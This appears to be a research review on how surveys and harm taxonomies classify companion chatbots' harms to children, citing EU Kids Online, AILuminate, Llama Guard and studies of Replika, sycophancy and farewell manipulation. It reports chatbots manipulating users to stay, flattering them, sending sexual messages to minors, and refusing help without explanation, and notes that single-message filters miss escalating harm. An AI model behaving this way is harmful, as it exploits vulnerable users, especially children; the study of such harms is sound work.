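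Age probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. If the 263 extra respondents were the only difference between the two reports, about half of them would have to have talked to AI about their worries, which is high but possible. Nearly all of them would have to have used it to summarise text, where the national figure is 39% and the comparative one 32%, and that is hard to believe. The two teams may also have weighted the data or treated missing answers differently, but neither report explains the gap.

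Both reports also classify every Czech child surveyed as an AI user, including the nine-year-olds. The main reason is probably that the Czech questionnaire's list of purposes had no option for children who had not used AI. The Austrian list had no such option either, and the two countries recorded the highest use, at 100% in the Czech Republic and 94% in Austria. A Czech child who had never used AI could tick "something else", as half the sample did, or tick nothing. The comparative report excludes children who did not respond from its percentages, so if non-users left the question blank, the Czech figure for worries is too high.

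### The rise in children upset online

*The EU Kids Online 2026 comparative study* (EU Kids Online, 2026) provides the newest figures, covering 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries. Fieldwork ran from April 2025 to April 2026. About two-thirds of the children regularly used AI tools. In the survey, 23% said something online had bothered or upset them in the past month, up from 7% in 2020, and only 48% said they felt safe online.

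The 7% comes from EU Kids Online (2020), which surveyed the children between autumn 2017 and summer 2019, at least three years before the release of ChatGPT. A quarter of them had been bothered by something online in the past year, so the 7% are those who had been upset more recently or more often.

EU Kids Online (2025) published the German version of the 2025 questionnaire, which the Austrian team used. Children report whether anything happened online in the past 12 months that was bad or unpleasant for them, with answers ranging from "never" to "several times a day". The new figure of 23% may therefore be the children who answered "at least once a month" or more. If so, these children are upset online repeatedly, which is more worrying than a single bad experience in the past month.

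Neither figure can show whether AI contributed to the rise, because much else changed between the two surveys and the question does not distinguish between causes of upset. A child would give the same answer whether upset by a frightening video, a cruel classmate or a chatbot conversation that turned sexual.

The comparative study's figures for harmful content are higher still. Four in ten children had seen bloody or violent pictures, 39% had seen material on how to become very thin, and 37% had seen material on self-injury. Three in ten encountered hateful messages at least monthly, with national figures ranging from 15% in Ireland to 40% in Serbia. In Italy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, 72% of children had been exposed to harmful content from other users.

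*European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media*, another EU Kids Online report on the same survey, gives a much lower figure. It draws on 29,169 children aged 9 to 16 and finds that "up to one in five" encounter some forms of problematic content. The two reports may have set different thresholds. The Austrian form lets children answer that they saw such content "a few times" in the past year, and including or excluding those children would change the result substantially. According to the age-bans report, its findings do not establish causes.

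### Whether a child could report a chatbot

In principle, the survey questions about AI and those about risk could both pick up harm from a chatbot. The AI questions cover what children use AI for, but not what it replies. One of the teenagers interviewed, a 17-year-old girl in Malta, had chest pains and asked a chatbot to reassure her. It told her she would be fine and nothing could happen. A 17-year-old boy in Germany had a chatbot draw up a sprint training plan. A younger child who did either of these things would have ticked the same survey answer, "advice on my physical health or fitness", although the reply about chest pain could have been dangerous.

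The option "I'm afraid of interacting with Gen AI", in a list of reasons for not using AI, is the closest the published AI questions come to treating the chatbot as a participant. In the five countries where children were asked this, 5% of those who had not used AI chose that option, but in Italy 18% did. The children were not asked what they were afraid of.

The table compares the wording of the Austrian form's risk questions with that of its AI question, in translation. National teams could add optional questions, so children in other countries may have had other chances to mention a chatbot.

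| Topic | What the question asks about | If a chatbot was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Upsetting experiences | Anything that happened online | The child can report being upset, but not the cause |
| Whom the child told | "One of these people" | The child must choose "someone I talk to online", "someone else" or nobody |
| Mean or hurtful behaviour | What "someone" did to the child | It depends on whether the child thinks of the chatbot as someone |
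| Sexual messages | Messages the child received, then who sent them | The child can report the message, but the senders listed are all people |
| Unwanted sexual questions | Questions "from someone" | It depends on whether the child thinks of the chatbot as someone |
| Harmful content | Content or discussions in which "people" talk about or show something | Unclear |
| Hateful messages | Messages or comments the child saw | The child can report the message, but not its source |
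| Uses of AI | Purposes in the past month | The child can report the use, but not the replies |

Suppose R, the 11-year-old whose Character.AI chats turned sexual, had filled in this form. She could have said she had received sexual messages, because that question does not mention a sender. She would then have been asked who sent them, with the options of family, friends, a boyfriend or girlfriend, schoolmates, teachers, someone she knew only online, a stranger, "someone else", or not knowing who did it. If she had chosen someone she knew only online, the researchers would have counted a human contact. If she had chosen "someone else", they could not have told what she meant. And if she had decided that messages from a program did not count, the survey would not have recorded them.

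The questions about harmful content do not clearly cover chatbots either. Both the introduction and the questions refer to people discussing or sharing things online that may not be good for the child. Read literally, this excludes a chatbot's explanation of how to eat dangerously little. Some children would tick the box anyway, since what matters to them is what they read. The answers therefore cannot show how many of the 39% who had seen content about being very thin had seen it in a chatbot's reply.

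The form is also inconsistent about confiding. A child who talks to ChatGPT about an upsetting experience can report this as a use of AI. But the question about whom the child told lists only people, so a child who told only ChatGPT might reasonably tick "I talked to nobody". The researchers would then count that child among those who kept the problem to themselves, and could not tell from this question that a chatbot had given advice.

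Translation also changes how the questionnaire presents AI. In the English wording that Jaron Bedrosova and colleagues reproduce, the options on worries and health are "To talk to about my worries and get advice" and "To talk to and get advice on my physical health or fitness". Both present the AI as something the child talks to. In the Austrian form, the option on worries mentions talking about them but not to whom, and the option on health mentions only receiving recommendations. The comparative report describes generative AI as a communicative partner, but its questionnaire, especially in German, records it as a tool.

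### How children describe the chatbot

In the interviews, children could describe AI in their own words. Katarina, a 15-year-old in Serbia, first met a chatbot when an update added My AI to her Snapchat account. She found it strange and said, "I don't know who I'm writing to. Someone's answering." A question about what "someone" did online might well have made her think of the chatbot. But this was her first impression, and she may have changed her mind later. Elsewhere in the report, a 15-year-old Serbian girl also named Katarina, presumably the same one, describes AI as an easier way to do something.

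Other teenagers compared the chatbot to a friend. A 14-year-old British girl said it could be "like an online friend that you never get to meet", which would also describe many of the strangers contact categories were meant to cover. A Latvian girl of the same age said it listens and gives advice. Ethan, who is 15 and British, thought AI could keep someone company while all their friends were away on holiday, presumably as a temporary substitute.

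Some children confide in a chatbot because it is not a person. Marika, a 16-year-old in Poland, found it easier to tell things to "something that's not alive" than to a real person, and said she would feel terrible if what she had told it ever got out. Sara, in Italy, tells a chatbot the names of the people involved in a problem to give it a clearer picture, and likes that it can't throw what she says back in her face.

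Marika and Sara clearly don't think of the chatbot as a person, yet they use it for something they might otherwise have asked of a friend. They value a listener who won't judge or gossip. They trust that the conversation will stay private, but the company running the chatbot may store it. Another girl in the study, Amelia, pointed out that a chatbot is a computer and that "all the data is stored".

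Children can feel something for a character they know is artificial. A 15-year-old Latvian girl who chatted with an imitation of the actor Glen Powell said it really helped, even though it was AI, because she knew she would never meet him. The researchers write that children who do this know that AI or another user is playing the celebrity, but that the feeling of reciprocity is authentic. Tine, a 13-year-old Norwegian girl, and others flirted with a chatbot to see how far it would go. Unlike R's chatbots, it would not treat a date as something romantic, and they concluded that AI isn't supposed to be anyone's boyfriend or girlfriend.

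These interviews show the range of views but not how common each one is. The researchers recruited only children who had used AI and interviewed nobody under 13, although R was 11 when she began chatting. The interviews also show a problem with any question about what "someone" did. Katarina and Marika could have had identical conversations with a chatbot and answered such a question differently, because one described the chatbot as someone answering and the other as something not alive. The results would partly measure what children think a chatbot is, and a country where more children thought of it as a person would appear to have more contact risk.

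### Surveys that ask differently

Britain did not take part in the EU Kids Online questionnaire, though British teenagers gave interviews. Its online safety regulator, Ofcom, surveys children aged 8 to 17. Ofcom's *C-OST Core Survey Questionnaire* (2025) asks whether children have "seen or heard something inappropriate" on an app, website or online game that made them upset, scared or uncomfortable. A chatbot's message could count, because the question isn't limited to things produced by people. But the examples are a video, a picture, a written post, a comment or something the child heard, none of which suggests a conversation.

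Ofcom also asks which services children use, from a list that includes Snapchat, WhatsApp and Roblox but no chatbot. A child who talks to My AI would tick Snapchat, and one who uses Character.AI would have to tick "another app, website or online game". If either then reported something upsetting, a researcher could not tell from the service's name that it came from a chatbot.

Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) found that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI, and that 11% of those users had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". That is about 6% of all children, well below the 15% in the European survey who had talked to AI about their worries. The two results are compatible because many children who would ask a chatbot for advice on a worry would not say they were using it as a friend, and because Ofcom's sample starts a year younger.

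The figure is higher when surveys ask whether a chatbot is like a friend than when they ask whether people use it as one. Internet Matters found that 35% of children who use chatbots say it is like talking to a friend. That is more than three times the share of AI users in Ofcom's survey who had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend. A child can think a homework assistant sounds friendly without ever using it for company.

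Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and EU Kids Online found that 72% of European children had used generative AI in the past month. The match is a coincidence. The European figure includes younger children and counts use for any purpose, so it includes a child who had only summarised a history chapter. EU Kids Online adapted its AI questions from an earlier survey by Common Sense Media and Hopelab, but the purposes it lists do not include companionship, so its results cannot give a European equivalent of the American figure.

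CyberSafeKids, an Irish children's charity, asks about harmful content and unsolicited contact in a single survey item, which avoids having to choose between them. A child upset by a chatbot could answer yes without deciding which it was. But the total would also include children upset by strangers or videos, and nobody could separate these groups afterwards.

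## Where existing AI harm taxonomies put the model

Chatbots are hard to fit into surveys of children's internet use, which are organized around people. Taxonomies of AI harm always include the chatbot because they start from the AI system, but they differ in what they record about it. Some list the kinds of text a model should not produce. Others record whether an AI or a human caused a harm, what a chatbot did to its user, or how the user fared afterwards. A list of forbidden text follows the content view, even if its makers never considered an alternative, while a list of things chatbots do to people comes close to the participant view.

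### Lists of hazardous outputs

Developers use lists of hazardous outputs to test models before release and to filter messages afterwards. MLCommons, a nonprofit association of technology companies and academics, uses one such list in AILuminate, its set of safety tests for general-purpose chatbots. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe how an open working group, mostly researchers and engineers, agreed on the list's twelve hazards.

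| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes; hate; defamation; privacy; intellectual property |
| Contextual (harmful only in some settings) | Sexual content; specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law |

Each definition separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. A response may give information about suicide, for example, but must not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. MLCommons grades a chatbot from Poor to Excellent by sending it 12,000 secret prompts, a thousand for each hazard, written as if by malicious or vulnerable users. The chatbot answers each prompt once, and a panel of language models judges whether the answer breaks a rule.

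MLCommons explains that because the AILuminate benchmark tests only single turns, it covers "content only" hazards, which arise directly from the machine's response. Ghosh and colleagues leave out hazards that emerge over a long conversation and the cumulative effects of repeated hazards. They also warn that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. AILuminate treats a chatbot's replies as content because of this practical limit on testing, and its makers do not claim that all harm from chatbots arises this way.

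Some of the rules fit companion chatbots badly. For example, characters in a story may say things that the AI system may not say in conversation, so a model writing a scene about two bank robbers can have one urge the other on. The user in that example only reads the scene, but on Character.AI the user is usually one of the characters, and the other character is talking to them.

The hate category covers only attacks on sensitive personal characteristics and explicitly accepts responses that demean people for other reasons, so a chatbot that told a lonely user they were worthless would not violate it. The definition of sexual content comes closer to describing an interaction, because it rules out "direct erotic chat" with the user as well as pornography. But testers can omit this category for products where sexual content is acceptable.

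The list has changed little since its first release. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) set out 13 categories, seven of which the benchmark tested, and raised the possibility of giving one test item several labels. That question largely doesn't arise in version 1.0, because human annotators need only decide whether a response is unacceptable under any category, not which one. The AI Alliance notes that version 1.1 kept twelve hazards. The larger family of tests in MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also keeps twelve.

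Other developers reuse the list and adapt it to the data they have. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups the twelve hazards into seven categories for a small filter. It merges some hazards, including child sexual abuse, because there was too little public training data to keep them separate.

Llama Guard, a model that developers run alongside a chatbot to screen its messages, uses nearly the same list. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents Llama Guard 4 as the latest version. Its 14 default categories match the 12 AILuminate hazards plus elections and code interpreter abuse. Nearly every definition begins with "AI models should not create content that".

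Llama Guard can use earlier messages from both sides to interpret the last one, but its instructions are to classify only that last message. None of its default categories describes a pattern across replies. Developers can write their own categories and could add a rule against ignoring a user's refusal. A rule about gradual escalation would be harder to apply, because Llama Guard classifies one message at a time.

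### General risk taxonomies

General taxonomies cover harms ranging from biased hiring software to environmental damage, so conversation takes up only a small part of them. Laura Weidinger and colleagues published an influential early one in 2021, when few people outside the field had talked to a language model. Alongside categories such as hate speech and misinformation, it has a separate category for human-computer interaction, which covers risks that arise when people talk to a model much as they would to a person, such as trusting it too much. In this category, harm comes from the exchange, though often more from the user's mistaken idea of the model than from anything the model does.

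The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from many such taxonomies and codes them in a common form. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), Version 4 added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, for a total of more than 1,700 coded risks. One of the new frameworks is a taxonomy of generative AI failures that Li and colleagues based on 499 publicly reported incidents.

The repository classifies risks by subject and by cause. The AI Incident Database applied its subject headings to R's chats ("Exposure to toxic content") and to Sewell Setzer III's ("Overreliance and unsafe use"). The first label describes the text and the second describes the user's behavior, but neither describes what the chatbot did during the conversation.

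The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI caused the harm. This helps with one of the hard cases by separating a companion app that produces grooming messages unprompted from an adult who uses a model to write them. But it would record "AI" for both a single wrong homework answer and months of romantic messages. It is also hard to apply when a company has tuned its chatbot to keep users talking, because the AI sent the messages but people decided what it should aim for.

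### Behaviours and roles

The most detailed taxonomy of what companion chatbots do is based on chats with Replika, an app in which users create a digital friend or partner. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) downloaded six years of public posts, up to March 2023, from the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. Many posts included screenshots of chats. Software converted these to text and used each message's position on the screen to tell Replika's messages from the user's. This produced 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, with each excerpt paired with the post it appeared in.

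Two researchers first coded 400 excerpts from Replika chats using a list of harms from existing AI taxonomies, such as financial loss and loss of agency. The list focused on outcomes and omitted manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity, all of which appeared in the chats. The team rewrote the list around what Replika did, borrowed categories from research on human relationships, and ended up with 13 behaviours in six groups.

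This failed first attempt is good evidence that general taxonomies miss something in companion chats. It is weaker evidence for the participant view, because the researchers switched from outcomes to behaviours and added ideas from research on relationships at the same time, and either change alone might have been enough.

| Category | Share of harmful instances | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial behaviour (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
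| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% | False claims about the world or about the chatbot itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse (6.4%), biased opinion (3%) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse (4.5%), self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on the user or misusing personal data, or seeming to |

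The shares are reasonable for comparing behaviours but poor for estimating how often Replika does harm. The researchers coded 2,000 random excerpts by hand and found harmful behaviour in 454 of them, or 23%. OpenAI's GPT-4o coded the other 33,390, and the harmful share of the whole dataset was 29%. So large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so GPT-4o probably flagged some excerpts that the human coders would not have. On the hand-coded sample, its agreement with them was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People also tend to post chats that delighted or disturbed them rather than dull ones. All the chats took place before mid-March 2023, and language models have changed a great deal since then.

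Several of the categories make sense only if the chatbot is a participant. In one excerpt, Replika admitted to having a crush on someone, and the user accused it of cheating. The admission is harmless by itself, and Zhang and colleagues count it as infidelity only because the user believed they were in a relationship with Replika. The definition of sexual misconduct covers advances that continue after the user has expressed discomfort or asked the chatbot to stop, so a coder who saw only Replika's messages could not always apply it.

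"Disregard" would cover the kind of failure that Egal and Taskin tested for, in which a chatbot helps with homework and ignores a child's injury. Zhang and colleagues have a similar case, in which a user said their daughter had been bullied and Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. They could classify this reply because their taxonomy includes what a companion fails to do. The category does not depend on romance or friendship, so it could also apply to a homework assistant.

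#### The four roles

Zhang and colleagues also classify the chatbot's role in a harmful exchange. They ask who initiated the harmful behaviour, and whether the chatbot took part directly or only encouraged or allowed it. Combining the answers gives four roles.

| | The chatbot takes part directly | The chatbot encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot initiates** | **Perpetrator:** it starts the harmful behaviour and carries it out | **Instigator:** it introduces the behaviour and prompts the user towards it, or makes it seem normal |
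| **The user initiates** | **Facilitator:** it joins in or provides help | **Enabler:** it endorses the behaviour or fails to discourage it |

Replika was a perpetrator when it told a user "You're a failure", and an instigator when it brought up smoking unasked and called it cool. It was a facilitator when a user pretended to pass it a joint and it pretended to pass more back. It was an enabler when a user praised the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler and it replied that it loved him too.

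Deciding who initiated the harm takes some judgement. In one role-play, the user wrote that they had fallen to the ground, and Replika responded by shooting them in the head. The user had started the role-play, but Zhang and colleagues discuss Replika here as a perpetrator because it introduced the violence. The term "adult-initiated" in the 4Cs has to be read the same way.

The line between direct and indirect involvement is less clear. An enabler "passively supports" harmful behaviour by failing to intervene, while a facilitator actively helps. When a user said they wanted to drink heavily, Replika replied that it would be a pleasure to help. Zhang and colleagues call this facilitation, though they admit it is unclear whether Replika could offer any real assistance. Another coder could reasonably have called the reply encouragement and chosen enabler. Zhang and colleagues report how often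 each behaviour occurred but give no figures for the roles, so it is hard to know how much such disagreements would matter.

Zhang and colleagues hold people accountable for the harm, even though their role labels seem to blame the chatbot and they write that an AI perpetrator "bears the highest degree of responsibility". When the chatbot is a perpetrator, they call for accountability from developers and organisations. When it is an instigator, they point to the developers' design choices, and they say that either of the other two roles suggests the organisation lacked safeguards. A taxonomy can therefore record the chatbot as a counterpart and still hold the company responsible.

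### Effects on users and traits of products

It is often hard to tell from a chatbot's behaviour how it affected the user. Zhang and colleagues could seldom determine the effect, because many of the Reddit posts did not mention the user's feelings. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked users directly, surveying 283 people, nearly all recruited through an online testing platform. Participants had to be adults in the United States with lived experience of mental health problems who had suffered a negative psychological effect from using conversational AI. The researchers analysed 290 accounts, 70% of them about ChatGPT.

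They sorted these accounts into 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts, such as a person's medical history or reason for using the AI. Seven people with experience of mental health problems then discussed the taxonomy in workshops. Separating the three parts makes it possible to show that one behaviour can have different effects. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with John and Leah, composite characters based on the survey, who both receive a harmful suggestion while upset. John is coping fairly well and only stops trusting the AI, but Leah already struggles with her body image, and advice to "regain discipline" leads to physical harm.

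The taxonomy also counts refusing to help as a harmful behaviour. One respondent asked an AI for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when it refused without properly explaining why. An output filter would let the refusal through, and AILuminate's guidance explicitly accepts refusals to give specialised advice.

Chandra and colleagues recruited only people who had been badly affected, so their survey cannot show how common such effects are. In 51% of the accounts, respondents described interference with daily activities, and in 8% the effects lasted up to a year or longer. Respondents judged for themselves what the AI had done to them, and some were already unwell at the time of the conversation.

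*Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on 30,305 Reddit posts and comments, 153 incidents from public databases, and 344 chat logs. Three researchers coded the material and identified 84 risks in six groups: mental wellbeing, behavioural and social development, toxicity, misuse and exploitation, bias, and privacy. The chat logs came from only 11 participants but included risks not found in the other sources, such as chatbots exploiting young people's developmental vulnerabilities. Some of the incidents have little to do with young people, including a Russian disinformation campaign about Ukraine's leaders.

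Yu and colleagues then sort the risks by how the harm comes about:

- **Escalating mutual harm:** a young person and a chatbot reinforce a harmful pattern over a long series of exchanges.
- **Intrapersonal harm:** a young person starts doing something harmful to themselves, and the AI supports it.
- **Interpersonal harm:** a peer or an adult uses AI to hurt a young person.
- **Autonomous harm:** the AI produces something harmful that the user did not ask for.

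These pathways record who started the harm, as Zhang's roles do, and the escalating pathway also records how it grew. But some risks don't fit the pathway Yu and colleagues chose. They put bonding with a chatbot under intrapersonal harm, which the young person starts, but in one of the two kinds of bonding they describe, the chatbot turns romantic uninvited, "mimicking grooming dynamics". That kind would fit better under autonomous or escalating harm. Filing it under intrapersonal harm wrongly makes the child look like the initiator.

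Some harms do not come from anything the chatbot writes. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) classify a product's lasting traits instead of its replies. They examine four traits in detail and fourteen more briefly. One of the four is vulnerability to "product sunsetting", meaning that a company can shut down a companion that users have become attached to. Another is that the relationship has no natural end. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of the chatbot if the two could no longer talk. The other two are high attachment anxiety, which in a person would show as a fear of being abandoned, and a tendency to make users feel protective.

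For each trait, Knox and colleagues trace a chain from possible causes, such as commercial incentives or training that rewards engagement, to harms such as reduced autonomy or worse relationships with other people. They define a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. This definition draws attention to the company, since only the company could have built the better version.

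The chains are hypotheses, as Knox and colleagues say. The researchers took the traits from real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, and included any they found plausibly harmful. This is a sensible way to find risks before anyone has measured them, but it cannot show which of the 18 traits do harm, or how much.

Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker offer doctors, parents and policymakers a shorter list in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, an opinion article published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in May 2026. The list, which they describe as preliminary, has five headings: data harvesting and privacy, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment and manipulation, and dependence through compulsive use. Under overtrust, they cite a 2021 voice-assistant study in which 65% of 6- to 10-year-olds thought an AI assistant could be a friend and 41% thought they could trust it with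 a secret. The study was published before children had access to anything like today's companions.

In *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, Markham, Remfry and colleagues reviewed academic and news sources from 2024 and 2025 and found 11 groups of harm. Their headings classify harms in different ways. "Exposure to sexual content" refers to what the user saw, "emotional manipulation" to what the chatbot did, and "overdependency and addiction" to what happened to the user. One conversation could easily belong under all three. This is no problem for a review meant to show the range of harms, but anyone using the headings for counting would need a rule for whether to count that conversation once or three times.

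### One incident under each taxonomy

Suppose a 14-year-old girl called Lena tells a companion chatbot that her friends have left her out. Over three weeks, it tells her that it understands her better than they do. It then starts a romantic role-play she didn't ask for and continues after she tells it to stop. When she later mentions a party, it writes, "I'll be so lonely tonight without you." She stays at home, feels ashamed and sleeps badly for a week. Other users had already complained to the company about the same character, and the company had done nothing.

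| Taxonomy | Likely label | Who began it | How it escalated | What Lena felt | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (Ghosh and colleagues) and Llama Guard (Meta) | None for the message about the party; possibly a sexual category for the role-play | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Toxic content or overreliance; caused by an AI | Partly recorded: an AI was the cause | Lost | Lost | Lost |
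| Zhang and colleagues | Sexual misconduct and manipulation; perpetrator | Recorded: the chatbot | Lost: each behaviour has a separate label | Recorded only if she described it | Partly recorded: the role points to the developers |
| Yu and colleagues | Bonding; breach of consent and boundaries | Recorded, but the label and pathway may conflict | Recorded, if the coder chooses the escalating pathway | Partly recorded: as a risk to wellbeing | Lost |
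| Chandra and colleagues | Overly intimate content; distress and social withdrawal; use for companionship | Lost | Lost | Recorded in most detail | Lost |
| Knox and colleagues | High attachment anxiety | Lost | Lost | Partly recorded: as reduced emotional wellbeing | Partly recorded: through causes such as commercial incentives |
| Radesky and colleagues | Sexual interactions; attachment and manipulation | Lost | Lost | Partly recorded: as a general risk | Partly recorded: industry and policymakers |
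| Markham and colleagues | Emotional manipulation; impact on real relationships; psychological harm | Lost | Lost | Partly recorded: as psychological harm | Lost |

The output lists do worst here, partly because they weren't designed for this. Llama Guard could take Lena's request to stop as input but would classify only the chatbot's latest message. The line about being lonely breaks none of its 14 rules. The role-play might break one if it became explicit, though a filter without Lena's age could treat her as an adult.

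A coder who combined Zhang's roles with Chandra's impacts would capture most of what happened: the chatbot began it, ignored a refusal and played on Lena's guilt, and she withdrew from her friends. The coder would need the whole conversation and Lena's own account of how she felt. Public incident reports often lack the full conversation, and filters never have the user's account. Chandra and colleagues also built their list from adults' experiences, so it might miss effects particular to a 14-year-old.

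None of these labels would cover the complaints that the company ignored. Knox and colleagues come closest with commercial incentives, but every company that sells companions has those. This company was different because it knew about the problem and left the character unchanged. An investigator would want to know that before almost anything else, but would have to add it separately.

### Which taxonomies use the 4Cs

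Yu and colleagues cite the 4Cs but found them insufficient. In their view, schemes for children's online risks are based on the assumption that harmful interactions come mainly from "human actors or pre-existing media", while a chatbot produces new material and adapts to the child. They argue that a chatbot blurs the line between contact (harm from adults) and conduct (harm from peers) because it can behave like either an adult or a peer. Both categories are kinds of interaction. Yu and colleagues assume that a chatbot interacts with a child and ask only whether it resembles an adult or another child.

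Yu and colleagues' category of toxicity separates content from interaction. "Toxic content generation" covers cases such as Lensa, a photo app that made sexualised pictures from ordinary portraits. "Simulated toxic interactions" covers chatbots that flirt with, insult or threaten a young person without provocation. This is close to the old distinction between content and contact, except that an AI both produces the content and makes the contact. Yu and colleagues add new categories rather than propose a wider definition of contact, so a helpline using the 4Cs would still have to decide where a chatbot belongs.

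Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Radesky and colleagues mention the 4Cs or argue explicitly for classifying a chatbot as content or contact. MLCommons uses the word "content" for its hazards, but only to explain the limits of a single-turn test. Yu and colleagues come closest to arguing how to classify a chatbot under the older categories.

Radesky and colleagues use the language of both views in one paragraph. They describe the danger as "grooming by social AI", which can be personalised and may have psychological effects like those of grooming by a person. Their remedy is a "zero benchmark for sexual or sensual content" in products that minors use. A chatbot could meet that standard and still do most of what a groomer does before the first sexual message.

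## The case for treating the model as a participant

Yu and colleagues take it for granted that a chatbot interacts with a child. Anyone who doubts this, or who accepts it but sees no reason for a taxonomy to record it, needs an argument. The fullest version has four premises:

1. Some harm lies in a sequence of messages, none of which is harmful alone.
2. The model shapes the sequence by adapting to the user, flattering, asking questions and sometimes taking the initiative.
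3. Users respond to the model as they would to a social partner.
4. A taxonomy should sort harms by the mechanism that produces them.

If all of these claims are true, a taxonomy that records only the text omits part of what causes the harm, and it should also record the model as a participant. Experiments can test the claims about messages, models and users, and researchers have run several large ones since 2025. The claim about sorting is a judgement about what a taxonomy is for.

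### Harm from harmless messages

No filter would flag the sentence "before you go, I want to say one more thing". *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested its effect when a chatbot sends it to someone who has just said goodbye. In the study, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with one of six fixed messages, chosen at random. Participants who got a plain goodbye sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds, while those who got the "one more thing" message sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. The same words would not delay anyone's departure in the middle of a chat, when no one is trying to leave.

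Eighty extra seconds does little harm, and paid participants may be more patient than ordinary users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for effects that build up over weeks. The researchers made five versions of an openly available model using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. At the warm end, the model joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and expressed interest in the user, while at the cold end it was formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

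People with the warmer models were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was higher by about the same amount. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. A month later, those who had talked to a warm model were not measurably keener on AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so the comparison between one conversation and a month of them is only suggestive. But they monitored participants' welfare throughout, and a few alarming messages seem unlikely to have produced the attachment.

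Harm from content can also accumulate, though. Hundreds of pictures of very thin people may harm a child even if no single picture would, and everyone classifies those pictures as content. So accumulation is a reason to record sequences, but not by itself a reason to record the model as a participant.

It also fits few of the known cases exactly. The chatbot in the BBC's case eventually sent sexual messages, and R's chats contained threats. A filter for harmful text could have caught both, but in the BBC's case only after the bot had declared its love and criticised the boy's parents. The dispute is over how much damage the earlier messages do, which these experiments can't measure because nobody in them went on to receive the later ones.

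### How the model shapes the conversation

Before their experiment, De Freitas and colleagues audited six of the most-downloaded companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the chatbots' replies for emotional manipulation.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
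| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot claimed to be hurt, pressed for an answer, or described its character grabbing the user by the arm. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. Because the audit used simulated users, it shows how the apps behaved in 2025 but not how often real people encountered these tactics. Users explicitly said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of real conversations from three other sources, though they did so more often in long ones. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, which suggests that they result from an app's design and are not inevitable in chatbots. Supporters of the product view can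 also use this point.

Flattery is a subtler way of shaping a conversation. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users or praises them more than the facts justify. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which forum readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

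Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those with a sycophantic chatbot came away about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other, 804 people read a made-up dilemma and a single AI reply, and answered as if the dilemma were theirs. The effects were larger, at about two points for being right and well over one point for repair. The final version in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all, and again finds that one interaction is enough to produce these effects.

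The larger effect among readers is a problem for the participant view. If flattery works at least as well on someone who reads one reply as on someone who has a conversation, a content label would seem to cover it. The two experiments can't be compared fairly, because people have firmer opinions about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, and the researchers chose written dilemmas in which most people thought the user was wrong. But they show that flattery can mislead people without any back-and-forth.

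The newest experiments last longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on the same model.

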